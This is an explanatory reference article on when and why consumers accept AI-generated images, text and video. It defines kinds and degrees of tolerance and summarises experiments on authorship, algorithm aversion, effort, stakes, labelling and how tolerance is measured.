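# Which uses of AI-generated content consumers accept, and why acceptance depends on context

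## What it means to tolerate AI-generated content

AI-generated content is text, images, sound or video produced mainly by a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator. People like some of it but are put off by some of it. A one-minute AI-made video about a poor ginger cat who loses his sweetheart to a rich white cat has drawn 186.5 million views, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of online talk about such videos. *Shoppers Want AI to Help Them Shop, Not to Fix Their Problems* (Toneguzzi, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,273 US online shoppers by the research firm Baymard, in which 60% said that knowing a product image was AI-generated would make them less confident about buying.

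These two facts are compatible, because few people watch a cat video to decide on a purchase or look at pictures of saucepans for fun, and because one figure counts views while the other counts answers to a question. They therefore give little help in judging other uses, such as a synthetic voice on an audiobook or a generated person wearing a real coat in a catalogue. This reference is for the sellers, studios, platforms, regulators and researchers who have to judge such cases, often before the public has reacted. They first need a few clearly defined terms, because "people hate AI content" and "people love AI content" each conflate several different things.

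### What a generative model makes

A generative model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large number of existing texts, pictures, recordings or films. Someone types a request, called a prompt, and the program produces something new that fits both the request and the patterns. A text model writes one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. Many image models start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that matches the prompt remains.

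For consumers, the important thing about this process is that it doesn't require a real subject. A camera can only photograph a bowl of ramen that exists, but a model can produce a picture based on what bowls of ramen tend to look like, and the result may not resemble the one a nearby restaurant sells. Similarly, a generated paragraph about a pension rule will read like other paragraphs about pension rules, whether or not the rule exists. This isn't a defect when the consumer asks for something imaginary, such as a dragon.

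AI-assisted content is work by people who used a generative model for part of it. It differs from AI-generated content in degree. Li and Banks mention that makers of short videos can now, with a few taps, produce a whole sequence from a brief prompt, turn a still image into a moving one, or lay an AI voice over an advertisement. The sequence produced from a prompt is AI-generated. A film that a carpenter shot in her own workshop, with an AI voice reading her script, is AI-assisted. Some cases are arguable, such as a family photograph that a model has animated.

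A rough test of how much a work depends on AI is to consider what would remain without the model's contribution. Removing the synthetic voice from the carpenter video would still leave a film of a carpenter at work, whereas the ginger cat's story would probably be reduced to a prompt and some editing. Makers have reason to care about this distinction because some put a lot of labour into mixed work and resent having it grouped with mostly generated content.

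The food delivery app DoorDash launched AI photo tools in April 2025 that improve the lighting, framing and look of the plating without changing the food itself, according to the design magazine Yanko Design. Uber Eats asked contributors to avoid submitting AI-generated or heavily edited images. A restaurant's photo of its own curry is AI-assisted if the restaurant uses AI to brighten it, whereas a curry picture made from a prompt is AI-generated. Yanko Design considers this distinction coherent but very hard to police.

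The terms "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" are also a poor guide to whether content shows what it seems to show, because they describe how it was made. A model can do a lot of work on a picture without changing what it shows. Relighting a photograph of a curry, for example, can alter nearly every pixel and still show the same dish. Adding four prawns alters only a small patch, so the picture still counts as AI-assisted, but it misleads customers about what the dish contains.

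### Degrees of tolerance

From here on, tolerance means a person's willingness to keep using, watching or buying something they know or believe is AI-made, whether or not they approve of it.

Tolerance depends on whether a person believes that content is AI-generated. Someone who mistakes a generated beach scene for a holiday photo isn't tolerating AI-generated content, because she doesn't know the scene is generated. A large view count can include many people like her, though the ginger cat's viewers probably realize he is generated, since he cooks and saves up for a ring. Conversely, a shopper who closes a page because she wrongly thinks an ordinary studio photograph is AI-generated has shown low tolerance for AI-generated content.

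Consumers may welcome AI-generated content, not care about it, use it despite disapproving of it, pay less for it, avoid it or protest against it. These reactions are listed roughly from warm to hostile, but they don't form a single scale, because in ordinary cases they can vary independently.

Suppose a father asks a chatbot for a bedtime story in which his daughter and the family's dog stop a flood. He welcomes the result. No publisher would print a book for one child, and he would miss the stories if they stopped. On his way to work, he passes a notice about recycling days with a drawing of a bin. He can tell that the drawing is AI-generated, and he doesn't care. He would be no better or worse off if the building's manager replaced it with a human illustrator's drawing. He might say "it's fine" about both the story and the drawing, so you couldn't tell from that answer whether he welcomes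 the content or only tolerates it.

People often consume things they disapprove of, such as junk food and gossip magazines. Li and Banks found the same habit among Reddit users discussing AI slop, a disparaging name for AI-generated content that people see as low in quality, mass-produced and unwanted. For some, it was a guilty pleasure. One user's "favorite brand of AI slop" was absurd disasters. View counts would make such people look like fans, even though they would criticize the content if asked for their opinion.

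Acceptance can also depend on price. Suppose a woman choosing a birthday card would pay $5 for one with a watercolour of a heron by a local painter, but only $2 for one with an AI-generated heron that is about as pretty. She would buy the generated card without any ill feeling at $2 but leave it in the rack at $5, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she accepts AI-made cards.

People may avoid an AI-assisted product without objecting to AI. Fortune (2026) reported a suggestion that some apps whose makers relied on AI are unpopular simply because they are not as good as apps by more experienced programmers. Someone who deletes such a recipe app because its menus are confusing may have no opinion about AI. The guilty viewer, by contrast, does object but keeps watching.

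Finally, protest is an attempt to change what other people make or distribute. The Reddit users in Li and Banks wrote about signing petitions, mass-reporting videos and cancelling subscriptions. Cancelling a subscription is also a form of avoidance, but signing a petition need not be. A subscriber can petition a video platform for a filter against AI-made clips and still watch them, and someone else can avoid them for a year without telling anyone.

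The scale mixes what people think, what they would pay and what they do, so its order is only approximate. On the definition above, tolerance stops somewhere between paying less and avoiding, so the petitioner who keeps watching still tolerates the clips. That may sound odd, but it seems better than including approval in the definition, because people with different jobs need different parts of the scale. A free video app shows the same advertisements to viewers who watch grudgingly as to those who enjoy the clips. A card shop that pays $3 per card cannot profitably sell to the woman who would pay only $2, whatever she thinks of the cards. A regulator may care a good deal about viewers who disapprove but keep watching, if they do so because the feed offers them little else.

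### Enjoying, relying on and acting on content

A person can enjoy a piece of content, treat it as evidence, or act on it. Each use requires different things of the content.

When people use content for enjoyment, the experience itself matters most. A joke needs to be funny and a tune needs to be catchy, but they usually don't have to match anything outside themselves.

Someone looking for a flat to rent uses a photograph of the living room only to find out about the room, such as whether the window faces a wall, whether there is damp above the skirting board, and whether her table would fit in the corner. Christian Holst, a co-founder of Baymard whom Toneguzzi quotes, similarly says that shoppers use product images to check what they are getting. In the rest of the discussion, "relying on" content means using it as evidence in this way.

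A saver acts on content when she asks a chatbot whether to pay down her mortgage or put $10,000 into an index fund, and then moves the money as it suggests. She adopts the chatbot's conclusion, quite possibly because she couldn't work out the answer herself, whereas the flat hunter draws her own conclusion from the picture. If the flat hunter visits before she signs, she will see the damp. The saver may not discover a mistake until years later, if she ever does.

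The uses often follow one another, as when people look at photographs of a flat and then sign a lease. But people can also study pictures of a flat they don't intend to rent, or take advice without looking at any evidence for it.

The same AI-generated file can be something to enjoy, evidence, or a reason to act, depending on the person and the occasion. A generated picture of a white villa above a blue bay is pleasant to scroll past. On a booking site, it is evidence about a villa, and under the words "book today, prices double at midnight" it is part of something that people act on. The forum posts that Li and Banks collected include real examples of these differences. Posters complained of fake animal footage and non-existent species presented as genuine, which one viewer may find charming and another may believe. One poster described parents who gave up prescribed medical treatment after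 watching AI-generated advertisements, though other people presumably scrolled past similar ones.

The stakes of a piece of content, for those parents or anyone else, are what a person loses if it turns out to be wrong or misleading. Stakes depend on the size of the loss, not on how likely it is. A generated cartoon of the solar system may well have the wrong number of moons, but an adult who glances at it loses nothing. Generated advice on drug doses could be right nearly every time and still have very high stakes.

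Whether people tolerate AI-generated content depends a lot on whether they can undo a mistake it causes. Research on furniture shopping by the Baymard Institute (2026), though not about AI, illustrates this. Shoppers have to judge from a product page whether a sofa will fit their room, and a mistake is hard to correct after purchase because furniture is heavy, often expensive and difficult to return once assembled. They check written dimensions, pictures that show scale, and other customers' reviews and photographs. A misleading picture of a cushion could contain exactly the same error as one of a sofa, but the sofa would be harder to return.

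Stakes also vary within each kind of use. A photograph of a sandwich is evidence of what a buyer will get, but usually nothing more than a lunch depends on it. A $200 mistake that irritates one household can use up another's food money for the week. Even content that people want purely for enjoyment can have stakes. A fan might pay $90 for a print because she believes that an illustrator she admires drew it. If a model made it, she has lost most of what she was paying for, even though the picture looks the same.

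### Two senses of authenticity

The fan would complain that the print isn't authentic. A tenant might say the same of a photograph of a flat but mean something different. A thing is authentic if it is what people take it to be, and people apply the word both to origin (who made the thing) and to accuracy (whether it shows what exists). The fan cares about origin. The print may show a city on the moon, so accuracy doesn't apply. The tenant cares about whether the photograph is accurate and probably not about who took it.

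An image can mislead people about how it was made or about what it shows, and it can do either without the other. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat with a photograph of the one upstairs, which has a better kitchen. The photograph is real, but it misleads renters about the flat. Now suppose a furniture maker publishes a generated picture of a sofa after making sure that the colour, proportions and stitching match the real one. A customer who takes it for a photograph is mistaken about its origin, but she will get the sofa she saw.

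Li and Banks found both complaints in the forums and analyzed them separately, as "factual distortion" and "provenance deficiencies". One of their examples of a complaint about origin concerns an AI-generated image with a message of acceptance for trans children. Commenters liked the message, and one wanted a human artist to redraw the picture because the idea deserved it. A redrawn picture would depict much the same thing, so the objection can't have been about accuracy. A seller can't resolve a complaint about origin by correcting the picture, as they could with a complaint about accuracy.

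The definition depends on what content is "taken to be", so the ginger cat video isn't inaccurate in any way that matters, because hardly anyone takes the cat for a real animal with real money troubles. By the same reasoning, a picture with a clear and honest AI label is authentic in its origin, because the buyer takes it for AI-made and it is. Yet some posters in Li and Banks rejected content simply because a machine had made it, and their objection doesn't seem to depend on concealment. In everyday speech, people call a picture inauthentic if its maker concealed the AI or if no person drew it. A shop that labels its generated heron cards has dealt with the complaint about concealment, but a customer who wanted a card that somebody had painted still has no reason to buy one.

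## Why the same technology is accepted in one place and refused in another

A customer who wants a card painted by a person may not care who drew the sign with the shop's opening hours. The same model could produce both pictures, so her reasons must depend on what she wants from each. Psychologists and marketing researchers have proposed several possible reasons. People may value the maker as well as the thing, doubt that machines are good at certain tasks, resent a lack of effort, worry about the consequences of a mistake, or think it wrong to use generative models at all.

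All of these explanations can apply to the same person, but it matters which one applies in a given case, because a remedy that addresses one may not address another.

### When the maker is part of the value

*The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer in 1937 for £1.8 million. Its value collapsed when it was found to be a forgery by Van Meegeren, although the painting itself had not changed (Jarrett, 2012, *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*).

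The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two explanations for why people value original artworks more than copies in *Art and authenticity* (2012). One, which they called performance, is that people value an artwork as the record of a creative act. The other, contagion, is that people feel the artist's touch has left something of the artist in the object. In one of five experiments, 180 people put a value on two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they tended to value the paintings about equally. The other half heard that the second artist had copied the first, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Everyone heard that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity doesn't explain the gap.

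In a test of contagion, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either largely by hand or with machinery. Jarrett reports that working by hand raised the value of the sculpture a lot but made far less difference to the furniture. *Why Artworks Are Like People*, in the art magazine Hyperallergic, describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. It asked 37 undergraduates to imagine that someone duplicates an artwork or a tool exactly and then destroys the original. They were less willing to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original when it was an artwork than when it was a tool.

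None of this research was about AI, but it suggests that people might value an AI-generated picture less as art, because it lacks an artist's touch and it is arguable whether a creative act produced it. Neither should matter much to people looking at a picture on a recycling notice.

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2020) proposed in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* that people prefer human to robotic work most strongly for things that express who they are. They asked 144 students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed, by a person or by a supervised robot, with identical results. The students preferred a human in both cases, but more strongly for getting a tattoo (5.03 on a six-point scale where higher numbers favour the human) than for having one removed (4.03).

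The experiment closest to AI-generated pictures used two printed posters of a skull. The researchers asked 322 people to imagine being a doctor who wanted one for the office, either to decorate the room or to explain anatomy to patients. They told participants that a person had designed one poster and an algorithm the other, and swapped the two descriptions for half the participants. Averaging the two groups cancels out any preference for one drawing over the other. Participants still preferred the human design for both uses, but about twice as strongly for decoration (about 1.0 points on a seven-point scale) as for teaching (about 0.5).

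Granulo and colleagues think people prefer human makers for self-expressive products because they want those products to be unique and associate robots with identical copies. In a study of 201 people buying glasses, participants preferred human-made frames but were indifferent about lenses. The wish for a unique product explained part of this difference, while love, quality and the importance of the component did not. This explanation may not hold for generative AI, which can make a different picture for every customer. If people still refuse one-off generated pictures, their wish for a human maker probably has some other source.

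Arthur Jago's 2019 article on algorithms and authenticity offers one possible explanation. Type authenticity is whether something fits its category, as a Thai restaurant does if it serves what diners expect of one. Moral authenticity is whether something reflects somebody's values. *Comment on “Algorithms and Authenticity” by Arthur S. Jago* (Carroll and O'Connor, 2022) reports that people judged algorithms less authentic than humans mostly because they rated them low on moral authenticity, and that people were fairly content with algorithms doing analysis. Carroll and O'Connor found the evidence compelling, but they noted that Jago himself called his two-question scales ad hoc, and they doubted that the idea extends to a Thai restaurant staffed by robots.

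The gap can shrink when people learn about the human origins of a machine. Across five studies, *Generating authenticity in automated work* (2022) found that this information made the machine's work seem more authentic, while giving the machine human-like qualities did much less. Stanford GSB (2022), Stanford's business school, describes a version in which participants read about a pioneering developer who had put a great deal of thought into an AI agent called Cyrill. This evidence suggests that a shop that wants to sell generated cards would do better to introduce the person who directs the model than to give the model a name and a face.

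*Beauty Is Human* (Zihan Chen, 2026) analysed a public online quiz in which 11,123 people looked at 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, judged whether a human had made each one, and named a favourite. People tended to believe that their favourite was human-made, and this held for all 50 pictures. AI-generated pictures made up 47% of favourites among the people most hostile to AI art and 60% among those most favourable to it. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of respondents picked an AI-generated favourite and believed that a human had made it.

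The quiz can't show whether believing in a human artist makes a picture seem more beautiful or whether people assume that good pictures come from people. The same paper reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before judging their authorship, and found the same pattern, which gives the second explanation some support. Either way, hostility to AI art did not reliably keep people from liking it. This should worry sellers who depend on buyers not knowing the origin more than it reassures them.

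Whether content is AI-made also matters more in some settings than in others. Researchers call one such pattern the "Replicant Effect". *Objection Overruled!* (2024) describes the original finding that people distrusted Airbnb hosts whose profiles they believed to be AI-written, particularly when AI-written and human-written profiles appeared side by side. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) argues that Amazon's bookshop is a similar mix, since readers can suspect any title and have no reliable way to check. By the same logic, viewers have little reason to be suspicious of an account that posts only AI-made cats.

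### What people think machines are good at

Early research on advice found that people were reluctant to rely on algorithms. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, people preferred human forecasts of how MBA applicants would perform, even when those forecasts were worse, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020).

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argued in *Let the Machine Decide* that distrust of algorithms depends on the task and is strongest where people see the task as subjective. In one test, they ran four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. People clicked on the dating advertisement more when the advice came from a human, but the source made no difference for financial advice. More people clicked on the advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it claimed that studies favoured "objective,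 quantifiable data" for choosing a partner. The research included more than 1,400 people in four online lab studies and more than 56,000 in two field studies. However, clicking on an advertisement does not show that a person would take the advice.

Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, drew a similar line between practical and pleasurable goods. They found that people believe AI is better than humans at judging useful qualities and worse at judging enjoyable ones, which they called the "word-of-machine" effect. Even for the same product, people can follow a machine's recommendation when they are thinking about usefulness and a human's when they are thinking about pleasure. In one study described by Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, participants who thought about property in practical terms chose the one picked by an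 estate agent's algorithm 60% of the time. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) describes another study, about a winter coat, in which breathability is a practical quality and fabric is partly a pleasurable one.

The belief seems to affect experience as well as choice. Melnick (2020), in *Word-of-machine effect with recommendation engines*, cites a study of 144 people recruited on a university campus for what they thought was a test of chocolate-cake recipes. It illustrates a tendency to give something pleasurable a lower rating after trying it if an AI recommended it.

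Longoni and Cian found that the effect reversed for practical goals when the recommendation had to match a person's unique preferences. A shopper might trust an AI to find the warmest coat, for example, but not to find the warmest one for her unusual build. The effect disappeared when a human and an AI made the recommendation together.

Not every study has found that people dislike machines on matters of taste. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people shifted their own judgments further towards advice from an algorithm than towards advice from a person. *Objection Overruled!* notes that this held even for judgments of romantic attraction, which seems to contradict the result from the dating advertisements. Perhaps adjusting an estimate in a study feels like a calculation in a way that asking for help with one's own love life does not.

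These experiments were run before most people had used a chatbot, so the participants' answers probably reflect the reputation of algorithms more than experience with them. Since then, people have remained fairly willing to take practical advice from machines. In *Objection Overruled!*, lay people could distinguish a language model's legal advice from a lawyer's and still favoured the model's. The evidence on health is less clear. Some participants in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) trusted information less because it was labelled as AI-generated and because they missed human empathy and accountability, but the objective tone of the AI's answers increased trust. Both the distrust of machines on dating and the trust in them on money may change.

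### Perceived effort

Suppose a groom gives a wedding speech and the guests learn that a chatbot wrote it. Even if they laughed at every joke, they complain that he didn't take the trouble to write it himself, which is hard to reduce to a complaint about quality.

Rae's *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) tested how much lower people rate less personal content when they think AI was involved. Humans wrote all the texts, which were short pieces of news, travel writing, health information and jokes. Each of 1,641 participants read three texts on one subject, presented in random order as the work of a named person, a named person "with AI assistance", or an AI. On a five-point scale, perceived effort averaged 3.24 for texts attributed to a person alone and 3.12 for those attributed to an AI (leaving out the jokes, which already differed in apparent effort). Satisfaction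 was also lower for the AI, at 3.27 compared with 3.36, and participants thought the creator less qualified. Ratings of originality, presentation and trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

These differences are small, about a tenth of a point. Satisfaction with the AI-assisted texts was 3.30, significantly below the human texts and not significantly above the AI ones. Rae's participants gave writers who used a model for part of a text little credit for the rest. In Longoni and Cian's work, by contrast, adding a human to an AI recommendation removed the resistance. People may think an adviser who shares a judgment with a machine is being careful, but that a writer who does so is cutting corners.

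The importance of effort is easy to overstate, though, because people rarely seemed to act on it. Almost none of Rae's participants said they chose one text over another because of who created it. They mostly cited their own experience and interests, or the amount of detail in the news stories. The market-research magazine QRCA Views suggests that AI imagery irritates people when it feels lazy, generic or like a secret substitute for work, while playful or openly disclosed uses often make them curious. These objections concern quality and concealment as well as effort, as ordinary complaints tend to. Effort alone probably matters most when the work is a message from one person to another, as the speech was.

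### What a mistake costs

If people refuse AI because they fear being misled, they should accept it more readily for a wedding speech, where little is at stake, than for uses with higher stakes. Two experiments provide direct evidence on this prediction.

OwnYourAI's *How AI-generated images affect human preference and trust in websites*, a consultancy's summary of the first study, describes an online experiment with 43 participants and six websites covering government and health, entertainment, and services. Each website had a version with photographs and one with AI-generated images. The researchers made the AI-generated images by writing prompts from reference pictures and refining the prompts in the image generators Midjourney or ImageFX. Participants said which version they preferred and which they trusted, first without knowing that AI had generated some of the images and then after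 the researchers told them.

Before disclosure, participants preferred the AI version in 60% of cases, and their trust was more evenly divided. After disclosure, their preferences were almost evenly split, and their trust shifted clearly towards the photographs. Trust in the AI images fell most for government, health and services and least for entertainment, where participants tolerated synthetic pictures more. The images were the same before and after disclosure, so their quality can't explain the change.

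The design has some weaknesses. Everyone saw the undisclosed round first, so attentive participants could have guessed what the study was about when the second round began. There were six websites across three categories, so one unusual website could skew the result for a whole category. And 43 people are few for comparing contexts, so the difference between entertainment and health needs a larger test. The first half of the pattern also appears in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), where 817 US adults rated AI-made headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, and disclosure lowered the rating.

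In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Jingruo Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 105 students, nearly all aged 18 to 22, six AI-generated social media images each. Three were low-stakes (mountains, animals and portraits) and three were high-stakes (protests, police and robot troops). Two images had a basic label saying that someone had made the image with generative AI tools. Two had a moderate label, which added a description of the image and the name of the model, and two had a maximum label, which also warned that such images may not accurately represent real events. The feed also included two real photographs without labels to make it more lifelike.

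The table gives the main results. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, so a value near 1 or below suggests no effect. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, and the differences are in points on a five-point scale.

| What participants rated | F for stakes | F for label detail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like or favourite it | 62.3* | 0.2 | Low-stakes higher by 0.39 |
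| Believable | 36.5* | 1.9 | Low-stakes higher by 0.45 |
| Manipulated | 15.6* | 0.2 | High-stakes higher by 0.31 |
| Would seek more information | 11.1* | 0.2 | High-stakes higher by 0.19 |
| Would share it | 5.0* | 0.6 | Not significant in the follow-up test |
| Would comment | 1.2 | 0.1 | None |
| Label was clear | 0.1 | 23.9* | Maximum above basic by 0.70 |
| Label was informative | 0.3 | 47.9* | Maximum above basic by 1.15 |
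| Label was trustworthy | 2.2 | 16.9* | Maximum above basic by 0.55 |

Longer labels were clearer and more informative, and they did not make people less willing to like or share the images. The effect of a label also did not depend on the stakes. Jingruo Chen and colleagues interpret the other half of the table as evidence that people are more sceptical of AI content when the stakes are high.

The table doesn't quite show that. People may well press "like" on mountains more often than on riot police whoever made the picture, and robot troops are less believable than a mountain regardless of the label. To separate dislike of AI from dislike of the subject, the researchers would have needed to compare the generated protest with a real photograph of a protest, but they used real photographs only as filler. They also labelled every generated image, so there was no unlabelled version for comparison.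 Finally, their high-stakes images were politically sensitive, but a student may lose nothing by mistaking a generated protest for a real one.

Rae's experiment counts somewhat against stakes as a general explanation. It tested the prediction that an AI label would do the most harm to news, followed by health, travel and jokes. With about 400 people in each group, the label's effect did not differ significantly by topic. Perhaps this is because participants didn't have to act on the texts. Readers who don't plan to visit the museum don't risk a wasted trip, and the disasters in the news stories were invented for the study.

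The case that stakes explain acceptance is weaker than it first looks when stakes are judged by topic. "Health" covers both a hospital's stock picture of a smiling nurse and a table of drug doses, and a mistake in the picture would not harm a patient.

### Objections that don't depend on the result

Some people would refuse AI-generated content even if it were flawless and beautiful. They think that companies wronged artists by training models on their work without permission or payment, or that using the models takes jobs from illustrators and actors. Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* objected to the water and energy that AI uses and to the replacement of human creativity.

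Better output doesn't resolve these objections and may make them worse. A reader who believes that a company took novelists' books to train its model has the same complaint about a good generated novel as about a bad one, and the good one is more likely to take a sale from a novelist. Licences and payments might satisfy her, but not someone worried about jobs, since a fully licensed model can replace an illustrator just as well as an unlicensed one.

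*Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) gives some indirect evidence of how much such objections affect what people accept. In an experiment with 1,171 people, AI-generated news images reduced trust in the news organization compared with real photographs, regardless of how the organization disclosed them. But people responded better when the stated reason for using AI was to protect victims' privacy than when it was to save the newsroom money. Readers apparently cared whom the AI was meant to benefit. This could reflect concern about displaced photographers, or a suspicion that a newsroom trying to save money on pictures also spends less on checking.

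Moral objections are awkward for researchers because they depend entirely on people knowing or believing that a model was involved, which the picture itself doesn't reveal. The hostile quiz-takers who chose AI-generated favourites had not abandoned their principles, since many of them didn't know that a model had made those pictures.

### Trusting a machine's advice but not its pictures

The experiments on advice and those on images seem to contradict each other. In the advice experiments, people accept a machine's recommendations on practical matters but resist them on dating and cake. In the image experiments, they tolerate AI most in entertainment and least in health and government. If the advice results mean that people find AI suited to serious subjects, they should also accept AI images on a hospital's website.

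People may accept AI in one place and refuse it in another because acting on advice is different from relying on a picture as evidence. People think machines are good at working things out, at least when numbers are involved, but an AI-generated picture of a clinic's waiting room is not a record of the real room. So a patient could reasonably let AI choose her clinic and still want a photograph of it.

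In *Objection Overruled!*, people favoured the machine's legal advice even though legal advice is a serious matter. Labels on AI-generated images seem mainly to reduce their value as evidence. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which a label lowered belief in an image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, but willingness to "like" the post by only 0.17 and 0.09. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers usually vary, and these are small effects.) Generated pictures meant to persuade can also backfire, as reported in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action when artificial origin is suspected*. One of its studies gave 1,494 Americans a call to action on its own, with a generated picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane, or with the same picture and an AI label. Here too, a viewer who doubts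 the picture loses the reason it gave her to believe in the disaster.

The distinction doesn't explain everything. Rae's review of earlier research includes people choosing a human doctor over a computer for diagnosis and treatment, even though medical advice is highly practical. Longoni and Cian's exception for unique preferences may cover this if patients think of their own cases as unusual, but that complicates the rule about practical matters. News reports don't fit easily either, because they serve as evidence, yet an AI label did not make Rae's news texts significantly less trustworthy.

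It is also less clear why people resist a machine's advice on matters of taste but tolerate its pictures in entertainment. Viewers can see for themselves whether they like a picture, whereas they have to trust a recommendation for a cake they haven't tried. But that difference doesn't explain the cake study, because its participants did try the cake.

Part of the contradiction may come from what the researchers measured. The advice studies mostly recorded whether people chose a human or a machine. The website study found its largest differences in trust, which people have more reason to think about on a government website than on one that sells concert tickets. People could lose less trust in an entertainment website and still prefer human entertainers, so the ranking might have been different if the researchers had asked which site seemed to have more soul.

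On balance, the distinction explains most of the practical side of these differences in acceptance, but only some of the side that involves taste. A good test would keep the subject the same and change the model's task. For example, a hospital website could use a model either to recommend a clinic to each visitor or to draw the clinics. If the distinction is right, telling visitors about the AI should reduce their trust in the drawings more than in the recommendations. If trust falls equally for both, the subject of health itself is the problem, and designers should stop looking for safer uses for the model there.

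### Three questions to ask about a new use

For somebody who has to judge a new use before any such study exists, the evidence suggests asking these questions:

1. Does the value depend on who made it?
2. Will people use it as proof of something?
3. What would an error cost, and who would pay?

A single bad answer can be enough to make consumers refuse a use, so adding up the answers like points would be a mistake. The questions also leave out people who object to generative models on principle, whatever the answers. A seller should find out whether it has many such customers before doing anything else.

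Most people would probably accept an AI-generated meme of a pigeon in a suit conducting a job interview. Hardly anybody cares who made it, it isn't evidence of anything, and a bad joke wastes only two seconds of the viewer's time. But if the meme shows a real politician with a caption quoting something she might plausibly have said, some viewers will take it as proof that she said it, and their mistake will harm her even if she never sees the meme. A platform that approves "AI memes" as a category would allow both.

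A novel doesn't usually serve as proof of anything either, but many readers care who wrote it. They may want to know what a particular person made of grief or of growing up in Leeds, and for them a generated novel lacks the main thing they were buying. Someone who reads four detective stories a week may mind much less, as long as the plot makes sense. If something goes wrong, the reader loses the price of the book and perhaps ten hours. Honest novelists also suffer when a site lists generated and human books side by side, because readers start to suspect them. Acceptance should therefore be low when readers choose a book for its author and higher when they choose it for its genre. A seller who is vague about which kind of book it is is likely to cause a good deal of trouble.

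Buyers rarely care who took the photograph of a house for sale, but they rely on it as evidence of the size of the kitchen and the state of the roof. If it is misleading, the seller gains extra interest and buyers are the ones harmed. Many will discover the problem at the viewing, after wasting an afternoon and losing patience with the agent, but someone buying from abroad may not discover it until after the purchase. Some uses of AI are still acceptable. As with the restaurant's curry, the seller can brighten a dark photograph without misleading anyone, but can't remove an electricity pylon from the view. Adding a sofa to an empty room is also harmless if the listing says the sofa isn't there.

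## Measuring tolerance: whom to ask, what to ask and what to count

An estate agent who adds AI-generated sofas to photographs of empty rooms could use any of four methods to find out whether buyers mind. She could ask them. She could show the same pictures to two groups and mention the AI to only one. She could show buyers a generated interior and a photographed one without saying which is which. Or she could add sofas to half her listings and compare how many viewings each half gets. These methods can give different answers, all of them correct, because they measure different things.

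| Method | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | What people say they accept | Whether they act accordingly |
| Experiment that changes only the label | How knowing about the AI changes reactions to the same content | Whether human work would have been better or worse |
| Blind comparison | Which content people like more when nobody tells them its origin | How they would react if they knew |
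| Market records | What people buy, watch or click on | Whether they knew about the AI, and what else affected their choice |

Surveys measure stated tolerance, which is what people say they accept. Revealed tolerance is what they accept in practice, as shown by how they spend their time and money and what they click on. A regulator worried about people who watch AI-generated content but dislike it needs to know both.

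### One story under two labels

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured both kinds of tolerance in the same people. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, nationally representative by age, race and gender, for a study that took about 12 minutes and paid $2.50. Everyone read a short biography of the writer Jason Brown and then the first part of an unpublished story. The researchers described the story as representative of Brown's work, but GPT-4 had written it. Brown had agreed to the use of his name, according to the *Pre-analysis Plan*, which also fixed the main outcomes before data collection. Half the participants were told that ChatGPT was the author and saw a picture of a robot at a laptop. The other half saw a picture of a person at a typewriter and were led to believe that Brown was the author.

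The story is about a professor who is struggling to finish a novel when a student emails him about using AI for her fiction assignment. The researchers stopped the story as he starts his reply, then asked participants the most they would pay out of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, and the most time, up to six minutes, they would spend copying out text to read it.

A random draw then set the price. Someone who had named 20 cents would get the ending for 12 cents if the draw was 12, but would miss the ending and keep the whole bonus if it was 30. This gives people a reason to name what the ending is worth to them, because they could miss it at a price they would have paid if they name less, or pay more than it is worth to them if they name more.

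Participants who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower overall. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated it about 0.8 points lower both on whether the narrator sounded authentic and on whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal. But they offered an average of 17.8 cents for the ending, compared with 18.0 cents in the other group, and both groups were willing to work about 2.3 minutes for it. Reading times for the first part were about 162 seconds and differed by about four seconds between the groups. The differences in money offered, time worked and reading time were not statistically significant.

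More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about the same amount for the ending.

One explanation is that the ratings and the offers measured different things. The ratings fell most on questions where the author's identity is arguably part of the answer, since a reader may think that no machine deserves a place in a literary journal, however well it writes. Interest in the characters fell by only about 0.4 points and their perceived complexity by 0.2, and neither fall was significant at the 5% level. The offers were for the ending, and a reader may want to know what the professor decides regardless of who wrote the story.

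The result is also less surprising than it looks. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, a fall in ratings of 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). That is about 7% of the average offer, which would matter to a publisher with thin margins. Abel and Johnson could rule out a fall in offers of more than about 3 cents, or a sixth of the average, but not one of 1.3 cents. So the experiment is good evidence that the label didn't drastically reduce demand, but much weaker evidence that it lowered ratings without lowering offers.

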